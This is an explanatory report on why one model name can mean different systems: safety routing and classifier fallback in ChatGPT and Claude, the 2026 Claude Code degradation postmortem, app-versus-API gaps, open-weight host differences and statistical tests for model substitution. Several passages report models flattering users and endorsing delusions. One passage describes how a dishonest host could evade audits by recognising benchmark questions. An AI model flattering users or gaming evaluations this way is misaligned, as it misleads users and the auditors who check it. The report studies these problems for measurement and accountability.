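On October 3, OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, and began using it to answer sensitive messages that users sent to Auto or to a non-reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updated model handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking did and answered faster. A distressed message to GPT-4o could therefore go to a reasoning model in September and to GPT-5 Instant in October, while the menu showed GPT-4o both times.

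OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Its evaluations compare the new default model with its August version, so they don't measure what a user who had selected GPT-4o gained from the switch.

In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its Free and cheap Go plans to reasoning models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that these users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, even for complicated questions. The dispute over GPT-4o ended in February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT but kept it in the API.

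OpenAI kept other kinds of switching. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. That month GPT-5.4 mini became the substitute for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it did not appear in the menu. In October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the name GPT-6 in the chat tab covered three models: Luna for Free and Go users, Sol for most paying users, and Astra for users who chose the "Pro" reasoning option. Two people comparing GPT-6 answers may therefore be comparing different models.

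For cybersecurity requests, OpenAI has moved toward telling users about model switches and letting them choose. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company could reroute suspicious requests from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the command-line program showed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add one to its other apps within days. For some requests to GPT-5.6 in the API and Codex, OpenAI instead shows a message that extra safety checks may take time and offers a retry on a faster, possibly less capable model.

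### Claude Fable 5's fallback

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5's visible safeguards flagged. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, but that figure doesn't measure the share of answers that came from Opus. After a switch, the model menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so one flag early in a long session can move dozens of later answers to the weaker model.

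According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its apps notify users of a switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and uploaded files, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. A user who returns to Fable 5 may trigger the same classifier again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back.

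Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Turning off switching doesn't make Fable 5 answer the flagged request.

### What the API returns

In the API, fallback is off unless the developer requests it. Without it, a flagged request returns a successful response whose `stop_reason` field is "refusal", so software that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories the response may give as the reason: cybersecurity, biology, frontier AI development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category can also be empty.

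A developer can have the API automatically retry a refused request, either on up to three models named in advance or on the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. Some categories, such as extraction of reasoning, have no recommended substitute, so the refusal stands. Anthropic does not publish which substitutes it recommends for each model. A developer who uses the recommendations learns from the response which model was used, and that model can change without any edit to the developer's code.

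Suppose a developer sends a request to Fable 5, which declines it, and Opus 4.8 answers. The response records this in three places:

- `model` names Opus 4.8, the model that answered.
- A `fallback` block in the content names both models and the category that caused the switch.
- `usage.iterations` lists each attempt, with the number of tokens each model processed.

The third entry is the most reliable. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later requests straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those answers contain no `fallback` block because no model declined the requests, so a developer who counts only the blocks will undercount the substitute's answers. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers against recording usage under the model they requested, since those records are wrong whenever another model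 answers.

One answer can also come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable 5 while an answer is streaming to the user, the substitute model continues from the text already on the screen. The start of the data stream names Fable 5, and only later entries show that another model finished the answer.

The record has changed since launch. In June, Bricken and colleagues listed three categories. None covered frontier AI development, because Anthropic first handled those requests with the hidden safeguard described earlier. At that time, when a classifier stopped a request before any text appeared, the stream contained no event marking the switch. By November, such answers began with a `fallback` block.

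At launch, Anthropic did not charge developers for the input if the model declined before writing anything. It now charges for such refusals in three categories, including biology, to make repeated attempts to get around the safeguards more expensive. It says these categories produce few false positives, but a biologist whose harmless request is flagged pays for both the refusal and the substitute model's answer.

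### The same name with a new fallback

In June, biology requests that Fable 5 declined went to Opus 4.8. By August 7, according to Anthropic, they went to Opus 5, a newer and more capable model. Cybersecurity requests continued to go to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 kept its name, and the change did not require new weights for it.

The destinations may differ because of Opus 5's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research tasks that worry the company most, so its biology safeguards are similar to Opus 4.8's. Opus 5 has its own fallback for cybersecurity, so if Fable 5 switched a request about writing exploits to Opus 5, that would probably trigger a second switch.

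Opus 5.5 also falls back to a different model, and in more areas than Opus 5. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 more capable in biology, so it added classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

| Selected model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No switch; hidden weakening |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, October 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
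| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |

Both Opus models refuse attempts to extract their internal reasoning rather than passing those requests to another model. When a request is switched, the apps show the same notice and label as with Fable 5, and users can turn switching off in the same way. Anthropic considers "account trust signals" when it refines these safeguards, so two people who send the same request may get answers from different models.

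A benchmark that allows fallback therefore tests a combination of models. If a tester ran the same biology questions on Fable 5 in June and October, the score could rise because Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8, or because the retrained classifier flagged fewer questions. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), helps separate these causes by recording which model produced each answer. However, Inspect's documentation can be out of date. UK AISI listed Opus 4.8 as the only permitted substitute for Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's *Fallback credit* also lists Opus 5.

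### How the two designs compare

| | ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | Claude apps | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user told? | Only on asking | Yes, by a notice and a label | The developer is; the developer decides whether to tell users |
| Can the user refuse the switch? | No | Yes, but the request stays blocked | The developer can leave fallback off |
| Does the record name the model that answered? | OpenAI described no such record | Yes, on the answer | Yes, in the response fields |

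Disclosing the model only when users ask works badly if the router chooses a model for each message separately. The question "Which model are you?" is a new message, so the router may send it to a different model from the one that wrote the previous answer. If users were right that questions about the model's persona triggered the switch, asking could itself cause a switch. The software can avoid this problem by labeling each answer with the model that wrote it.

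The case for letting users refuse a switch is less clear. Anthropic can offer that choice safely because Fable 5 still won't answer the flagged request. OpenAI could also have paused the conversation, but a pause could leave someone in acute distress without a reply. An automatic switch is easier to defend in that situation, and OpenAI could have added a label naming the model.

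## How default settings and context handling degraded Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. In its April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited how much Claude wrote. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

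### What the harness decides

Each time Claude Code runs a tool, the harness sends the model a new request with the result. For every request, the harness sets the reasoning effort and selects the system prompt, the tool descriptions and how much of the history to include. These choices are one reason the same model can score differently on benchmarks in different harnesses.

Tool descriptions are the least obvious of the four. A description tells the model what a tool does and when to use it. The model processes every description before the conversation, even if it never calls the tool, so the descriptions (T in the earlier notation) affect the probability of every token, as the system prompt s does. A description can therefore work as an instruction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who blamed careless work on the guidance for Claude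 Code's Read tool, which told the model not to re-read files. If the user was right, the description made the work worse by discouraging the model from using the tool.

Anthropic edited tool text several times that spring, according to its *Changelog* (2026). On March 26, Claude Code began cutting descriptions from external tool servers to 2 KB, which removed any instructions past that point. A day later it cut the listed descriptions of skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) to 250 characters, and on April 13 it raised that limit to 1,536. Anthropic published no measurement of how these edits affected Claude's behavior. The experiments on system prompts make a side effect plausible. Researchers could test for one directly by running the same tasks with and without the description of a tool that none of them needs.

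### March 4: less reasoning by default

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with high effort as the default. At launch, it advised people to try medium if the model overthought a task. Some Claude Code users then found that the model used a great many tokens and thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and was much faster on most tasks. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code sends an effort level with each request, so changing the default affected everyone who had not picked a level.

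Anthropic explained this change in a dialog in the product. The release note, preserved in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, called medium "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". It mentioned only Opus 4.6 and only Max and Team subscribers.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a startup notice and an effort selector, and brought back the "ultrathink" keyword, which raised effort for one turn. Most users still stayed on medium effort. Some may have preferred the speed, and others may never have connected the setting with the worse answers, so users who keep an announced default have not necessarily chosen it.

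Anthropic went back to high effort on April 7, the end date in the postmortem, but that day's changelog lists the change only for Team and Enterprise customers and people who use an API key or one of three cloud hosts. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 about two weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026).

### March 26: a bug that discarded reasoning

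Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. The host also caches its processing of the conversation, but it drops the cache once a session has been idle for an hour and must process everything again at the next message. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave an extreme example on Hacker News, in which a user returning to a 900,000-token session would use up a large part of their rate limit with one message. His team first tried tips and notices, then tried leaving out old tool results, messages or reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning worked best.

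Anthropic meant the software to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn until the user restarted the program. Suppose a programmer works with Claude on a memory leak for 20 turns and then takes a long lunch. Under the intended design, Claude loses its reasoning from turns 1 to 19, but at turn 30 it still has its reasoning from turns 20 to 29. With the bug, it has only its reasoning from turn 29. The history still contains the edits, so Claude can see that it changed a timeout in turn 24 but not why, and it may undo the change. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude loses even its reasoning from the current turn.

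Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because removing reasoning on every turn changed the stored text, so the host had to process it again. It fixed the bug on April 10.

Anthropic called resuming an idle session a "corner case", but some heavy users did it routinely. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Several people in the Hacker News thread objected to the design as well as the bug. One used long sessions to build up Claude's understanding of a subject and wanted the software to ask before discarding that work.

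InfoQ quotes another commenter, who suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money and gave latency as an excuse. The postmortem gives both latency and the cost to users as reasons. All three changes would also have saved Anthropic computing power if they had worked as intended, so the changes alone don't show which motive mattered most.

### April 16: a limit on words

Opus 4.7 came out on April 16. It tends to write at length, which helps on hard problems but uses more output tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten its output through training, changes to how its reasoning was displayed, and a new line in the system prompt: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The same line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

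Coding quality fell, though Anthropic doesn't explain why. Between tool calls, Claude often writes down what it has found and what it will try next. Limiting that text leaves Claude less to build on in later steps. The decline also resembles a result from Cho and colleagues, whose judge model rated "concise" answers as less expert.

Anthropic added the prompt line to prepare for Opus 4.7, but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower. Anthropic blames the line in combination with other prompt changes, and removed it on April 20.

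InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after that date. The user objected to the wording "short and concise", which was not in the line Anthropic removed, so both accounts may be true. The user wrote a script to counteract the instructions and found that the output improved. InfoQ treats this as support for the postmortem, but it is weak support because it is one person's impression without a comparison run.

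### One timeline, several faults

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Reasoning bug | Word limit | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Medium | No | No | Shallower work |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium | Yes | No | Shallower work; forgetfulness after a long break |
| April 7 to 10 | High; still medium on Pro and Max | Yes | No | Forgetfulness after a long break |
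| April 10 to 16 | High; still medium on Pro and Max | No | No | Nothing, except shallower work on Pro and Max |
| April 16 to 20 | High; still medium on Pro and Max | No | Yes | Short messages and slightly worse code |

By the postmortem's dates, the medium default and the reasoning bug overlapped from March 26 to April 7, none of the three changes was in effect from April 10 to 16, and the three were never all in effect at once. But the release notes show that Pro and Max subscribers who kept the default setting and the older models had medium effort throughout, so there was no week in which Claude Code worked for them as it had in February.

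Colleagues on the same Team plan, all using Opus 4.6, could have noticed different problems with Claude Code. One might have complained in mid-March that its fixes were superficial, another on April 8 that it had lost track of its plan during a lunch break, and a third on April 17 that it no longer explained what it was doing. A fourth, who started a new session for every task, would have noticed no problem on April 8. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

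The launch of Opus 4.7 made comparisons even harder. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code set effort to xhigh, a new level above high, the first time a user switched to that model. A Max subscriber who switched on April 16 therefore got a new model, an effort level two steps higher and the word limit on the same day.

Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, tried to measure the decline by analyzing 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. According to TechRadar, she linked the decline to a feature that redacts Claude's reasoning. The postmortem does not list that feature as a cause. The lower effort default could also explain her main finding, since a model that thinks less may start editing sooner. Logs from ordinary use are not enough to separate the effects of two overlapping changes.

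Other changes could have added to the confusion. Anthropic's changelog lists 23 versions of Claude Code from March 25 to April 18. One of them, released on April 1, fixed a bug that had inserted the same project instruction files dozens of times in long sessions.

### Why testing didn't prevent this

Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort would produce slightly worse results, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

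The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the employees who use Claude Code every day. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so short tests missed it. Many employees also ran internal builds that differed from the public one, and an experiment on those builds made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public builds. If users had the same display change, many may have avoided the bug, but Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were affected. The company took more than a week to find the cause. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

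For the word limit, several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. The 3% drop appeared only during the investigation, when Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. A drop of that size is easy to miss. Take an invented evaluation with 500 coding tasks and a true success rate of 80%. Chance alone gives the score of one run a standard error of

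√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a real drop of 3 points would often look like noise. Reducing that error to 1.5 points would take about 1,400 tasks. Someone who checks many evaluations will also eventually find a drop in one of them by luck, but this drop appeared with both Opus models, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

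Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It credits the users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

### Promised controls and what followed

Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It also promised to restrict edits meant for one model to that model, and to release any change that might make Claude less intelligent gradually, after a trial period. More employees would use the exact public build, and the automated code reviewer would have access to more repositories. The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

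LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers needed information during the incident, not several weeks later, and accused Anthropic of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. The accusation fits the clearing of old reasoning and the word limit, which the release notes for March 26 and April 16 did not mention. It is unfair regarding the effort change, which Anthropic announced. The notes for the versions that fixed the two unannounced changes, including Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.116* (2026), did not mention the repairs.

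Effort settings have since become easier to track. The release that raised the default for Pro and Max also added the effort level to the usage data that organizations can collect, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, so a company can now notice when a default changes. The same release added an offer to summarize a large idle session before Claude re-reads it, which gives users something like the choice they had asked for on Hacker News. For later models, Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) lists high as the default effort for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists medium for Opus 5.5 in the API.

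Less evidence is available about the system prompt. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.190* (2026), an entry by an outside tracker, records that a June 24 patch release reworded several prompts, including the instructions for plan mode and the guidance on managing context. The entry contains no test results, so readers can't use it to check whether Anthropic ran the evaluations it had promised.

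## Why one named model behaves differently across apps, APIs and hosts

The changes that degraded Claude Code were all in its harness, so they did not affect developers who called the same models through Anthropic's API. One model name can therefore cover several configurations at the same time. A company's app and its API usually differ in system prompt, tools, memory and filters. Hosts of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can run those weights differently, and some serve another model under the same name.

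### A company's app and its API

The system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its apps don't apply to its API. The lack of a system prompt can by itself make a large difference to a model's answers, as it did to Grok's political answers.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the app and the API. They submitted each question both ways within seconds, opened a fresh browser session each time, and turned off memory and, where they could, tools. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and all seven systems did better that way, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The largest gap, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, was about as big as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both ran through the API.

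Some individual gaps were much wider. One benchmark presents a personal dispute twice, with the moral roles reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API, which means the app version flattered users far more often. Rankings also flipped on a test of social bias, where GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it in the app (90.8% to 93.9%).

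The system prompt may explain why the apps are less consistent than the APIs, but it doesn't seem to explain why they score lower. For five of the models, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests. Repeated runs then agreed with each other 95.4% of the time, down from 97.2% and close to the app's 94.8%. But the average size of the accuracy gap between app and API, ignoring its direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference, and changing the reasoning effort mattered in only one of eight trials. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, though, and the researchers could not verify that each app ran the same weights as the API.

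The API can behave better or worse than the app, depending on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas for 20 turns, and people graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and endorsing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app behaved worse. Each condition had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the sizes of these gaps are rough. Still, because the gap reversed between models, no fixed adjustment can turn an API result into an estimate for the app.

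Routing may explain part of the GPT-4o result, because ChatGPT began sending some sensitive messages to other models in September 2025. Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot test that router at scale through the API.

They also found that one endpoint (an address to which developers send requests for a particular model) changed over time. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5's chat endpoint showed about ten times as much negative behavior as positive on the same 14 opening prompts. By early October the ratio had reversed, though the identifier was still gpt-5-chat-latest. OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-5 Instant on October 3, which could explain the reversal if the later tests came after that date.

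### Hosts of one open-weight model

A host that downloads an open-weight model must decide how to run it. Many hosts quantize the weights, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the probability of every token. Hosts also choose defaults for temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, and they may cap the length of a conversation or an answer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, allows 98,304 tokens per answer when it tests Kimi on competition mathematics, so a host with a much lower cap could cut off a long solution before it reaches the result.

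The chat template can also differ. Meta's Llama 3.1 had a default template that inserted the current date. In the summer of 2024, Stanford researchers found from token counts that the hosts they tested were not using it. By October, the host Together AI had switched to it, so the model there began receiving the date.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much damage small template faults can do. vLLM is open-source software for running language models. An engineer used it to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 on a set of 4,000 requests, many of which called for a tool. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, but the vLLM version produced 218. The engineer found three faults:

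- The template should have ended the input with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM dropped the setting that adds this marker, so the model often continued the user's text when it should have answered.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list format that the template didn't expect, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- The model sometimes gave a tool call an ID in the wrong format, usually after seeing one like it earlier in the conversation. vLLM's parser then discarded the whole call.

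After repairs to the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining gap came from calls that failed validation, including some to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's API prevents calls to unlisted tools with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that match the available tools. The API also converts old tool-call IDs to the right format before they reach the model. Part of the tool-calling skill that developers attributed to Kimi therefore came from Moonshot's product layer, which isn't included in the download.

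According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users repeatedly reported odd benchmark scores after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, and wrong sampling settings caused many of them. The company therefore fixed temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for the model's thinking mode in its own API. It then found wide differences between its API and other hosts, and published a set of tests for those hosts. The first checks that a host enforces the right settings. Others cover image input, tool calls, coding, and long mathematical answers, which can expose quantization damage that short benchmarks miss.

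Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether a model's tool calls are well formed and whether it makes them at the right moments. In results from November 15, 2025, every tool call was well formed on both Moonshot's API and Fireworks, another host. But the model made 1,958 calls on Moonshot's API and 1,703 on Fireworks, or 13% fewer. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so it helps that outsiders can run most of the tests themselves.

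### How to test whether two endpoints match

Benchmark scores can miss a change, because two endpoints may get the same number of questions right while answering quite differently. The method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead collects many answers to the same prompts from both endpoints and tests whether answers from different endpoints are as similar as answers from the same one.

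Let P and Q be the two endpoints' distributions of answers to a prompt, and let k(a, b) measure how similar two answers are. Take two independent answers y and y′ from P, and two more, z and z′, from Q. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E stands for the average over all possible answers. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

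Suppose someone asks two hosts to name a color, four times each. Host A answers blue, blue, blue, green. Host B answers green, green, green, blue. Let k be 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Three of the six pairs of A's answers match, so k averages 0.5 for A, and likewise for B. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each host, six match, so k averages 0.375 across hosts. The estimated MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

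To find out whether 0.25 is more than chance would produce, the tester mixes all eight answers, deals them into two new groups of four and computes the MMD again. If the hosts are the same, the labels A and B carry no information, so the real grouping should look like any other. There are 70 ways to deal the answers:

| Blue answers in the first group | Ways to deal them | Estimated MMD |
|---|---|---|
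| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 2.00 |

An estimate can fall below zero because the calculation leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself. The MMD is at least 0.25 in 34 of the 70 deals, which gives a p-value of 34/70, or about 0.49, so the test finds no evidence of a difference. If A had answered blue four times and B green four times, only two deals would have matched the observed 2.00, for a p-value of about 0.03. More answers also make a difference easier to detect. With 40 from each host in the original proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a gap as large as the one observed.

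Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues' test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Because the test compares each position separately, without accounting for how words combine, it can miss some differences no matter how many answers are collected.

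### What audits of hosts have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from Meta's published weights at both full and half precision. Eleven failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed for every model, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed throughout. (Liang cofounded Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

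The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as Llama 3 8B's outputs differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Perplexity's answers were less varied, which could happen without a model swap if the host ignored the requested temperature.

Those results are now history, since the hosts and models have changed, but later audits face the same problem of telling a different setting from a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a paper from 2025, describes how a dishonest host could make detection harder. It could recognize benchmark questions and answer only those with the advertised model, or it could use a cheaper model for a random share of requests. If that share is ρ and the cheaper model's distribution is M, then Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρM, and the formula above gives

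MMD(P, Q) = ρ² × MMD(P, M)

A host that replaces one answer in ten therefore produces only 1% of the distance that a full replacement would. *API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on such small shares because they save a host money while leaving most answers untouched. It also warns that honest hosts choose their own temperature, cutoffs and default prompts, often without documenting them, so an auditor who compares a host with a single reference setup can mistake these choices for fraud.

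*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often one audit mistakes a changed setting for a different model. The audit flagged 78% of cases in which a different model had written all the answers, and 8% of cases in which only the temperature had changed slightly. The paper presents this as evidence that the audit can tell the two apart. But the audit also flagged 61% of cases in which the model stayed the same and only its reasoning effort moved between minimum and high. Its estimate of the share of replaced answers separates the causes better, at 53% for a different model and 14% for a change in effort. A customer who sees only a flag can't tell whether the host has substituted another model or lowered the default reasoning effort.

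Evidence of false labels is stronger for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combined the test by Gao and colleagues with a method that identifies models by their characteristic answers. Endpoints that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from OpenAI's own under both methods. According to the paper, passing Gao's test doesn't guarantee that a service is genuine, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

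### What DeepSeek's app withholds

Open weights also let researchers distinguish what a company's app filters out from what the model itself withholds. In DeepSeek's official app, the reasoning model R1 runs behind filters on the company's servers. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), these filters interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the political status of Taiwan. A downloaded copy of R1 runs without these filters but retains any behavior it learned in training.

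*R1dacted* (2025) compared downloaded models with the official web chatbots and found many prompts that the downloaded models answered but the chatbots censored. The difference was largest for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which censored very little when the researchers ran it themselves and much more on its official site.

R1's weights also cause it to leave out information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained many more of the prompt's key terms than the answer did. This pattern suggests that the omissions come from training, because a filter that blocks or erases whole answers would not leave a complete reply with only the sensitive terms missing. Running R1 on another host would remove DeepSeek's filters but probably not these omissions.

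A filter can also sit in front of an API. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error code for some of them. This suggests that a filter rejected those questions before they reached the model. A study that counts such errors as refusals would attribute the filter's behavior to the model's weights.

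### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Differences this large can arise without filters or a second host. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

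The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model. Under it, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself between requests. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from its earlier work.

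| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored higher than it did with the Standard harness at any level. The adapter runs cost less at every level and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

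Astra probably gains so much because it doesn't have to rebuild its understanding of a game from brief notes at every step. The Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning caused a similar loss of context. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain from the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize turned both on together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

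The Standard score is useful for comparisons between companies, while the adapter score is closer to what a developer who uses OpenAI's own features can expect. Mixing the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW's own journalists, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. That comparison makes Astra look almost 13 times as good as Sol, but Astra scored about eight times as high when both used the Standard harness.

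### When a company objects to an API test

Most researchers test models through APIs because APIs are cheap and easy to automate. A company can then reply that the researchers tested the wrong product, as Meta did in 2024. That January, more than 40 election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to 26 questions a voter might ask. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, had collected the answers through APIs. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that most raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. None of the models produced the correct answer that Texas bans campaign clothing, such as a MAGA hat, at the polls.

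Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Proof News's analysis was "meaningless" because it used APIs. He said the public would ask Meta AI, the company's chatbot, rather than Llama 2, a model for developers. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot, and Anthropic said a planned pop-up directing voters to reliable information would not appear through its API. Proof News acknowledged the limitation but replied that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may use them without knowing it. Perplexity Labs and Poe, for example, offered chatbots that used Llama 2. Meta's guide for Llama 2 developers made them responsible for assessing risks and didn't mention elections.

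Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a later test in which reporters put six of the questions to the free consumer apps. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. These answers were not very informative, but they contained no false information. ChatGPT and Claude did not send users to voting websites as their makers had promised, though both answered the Texas question more accurately than before.

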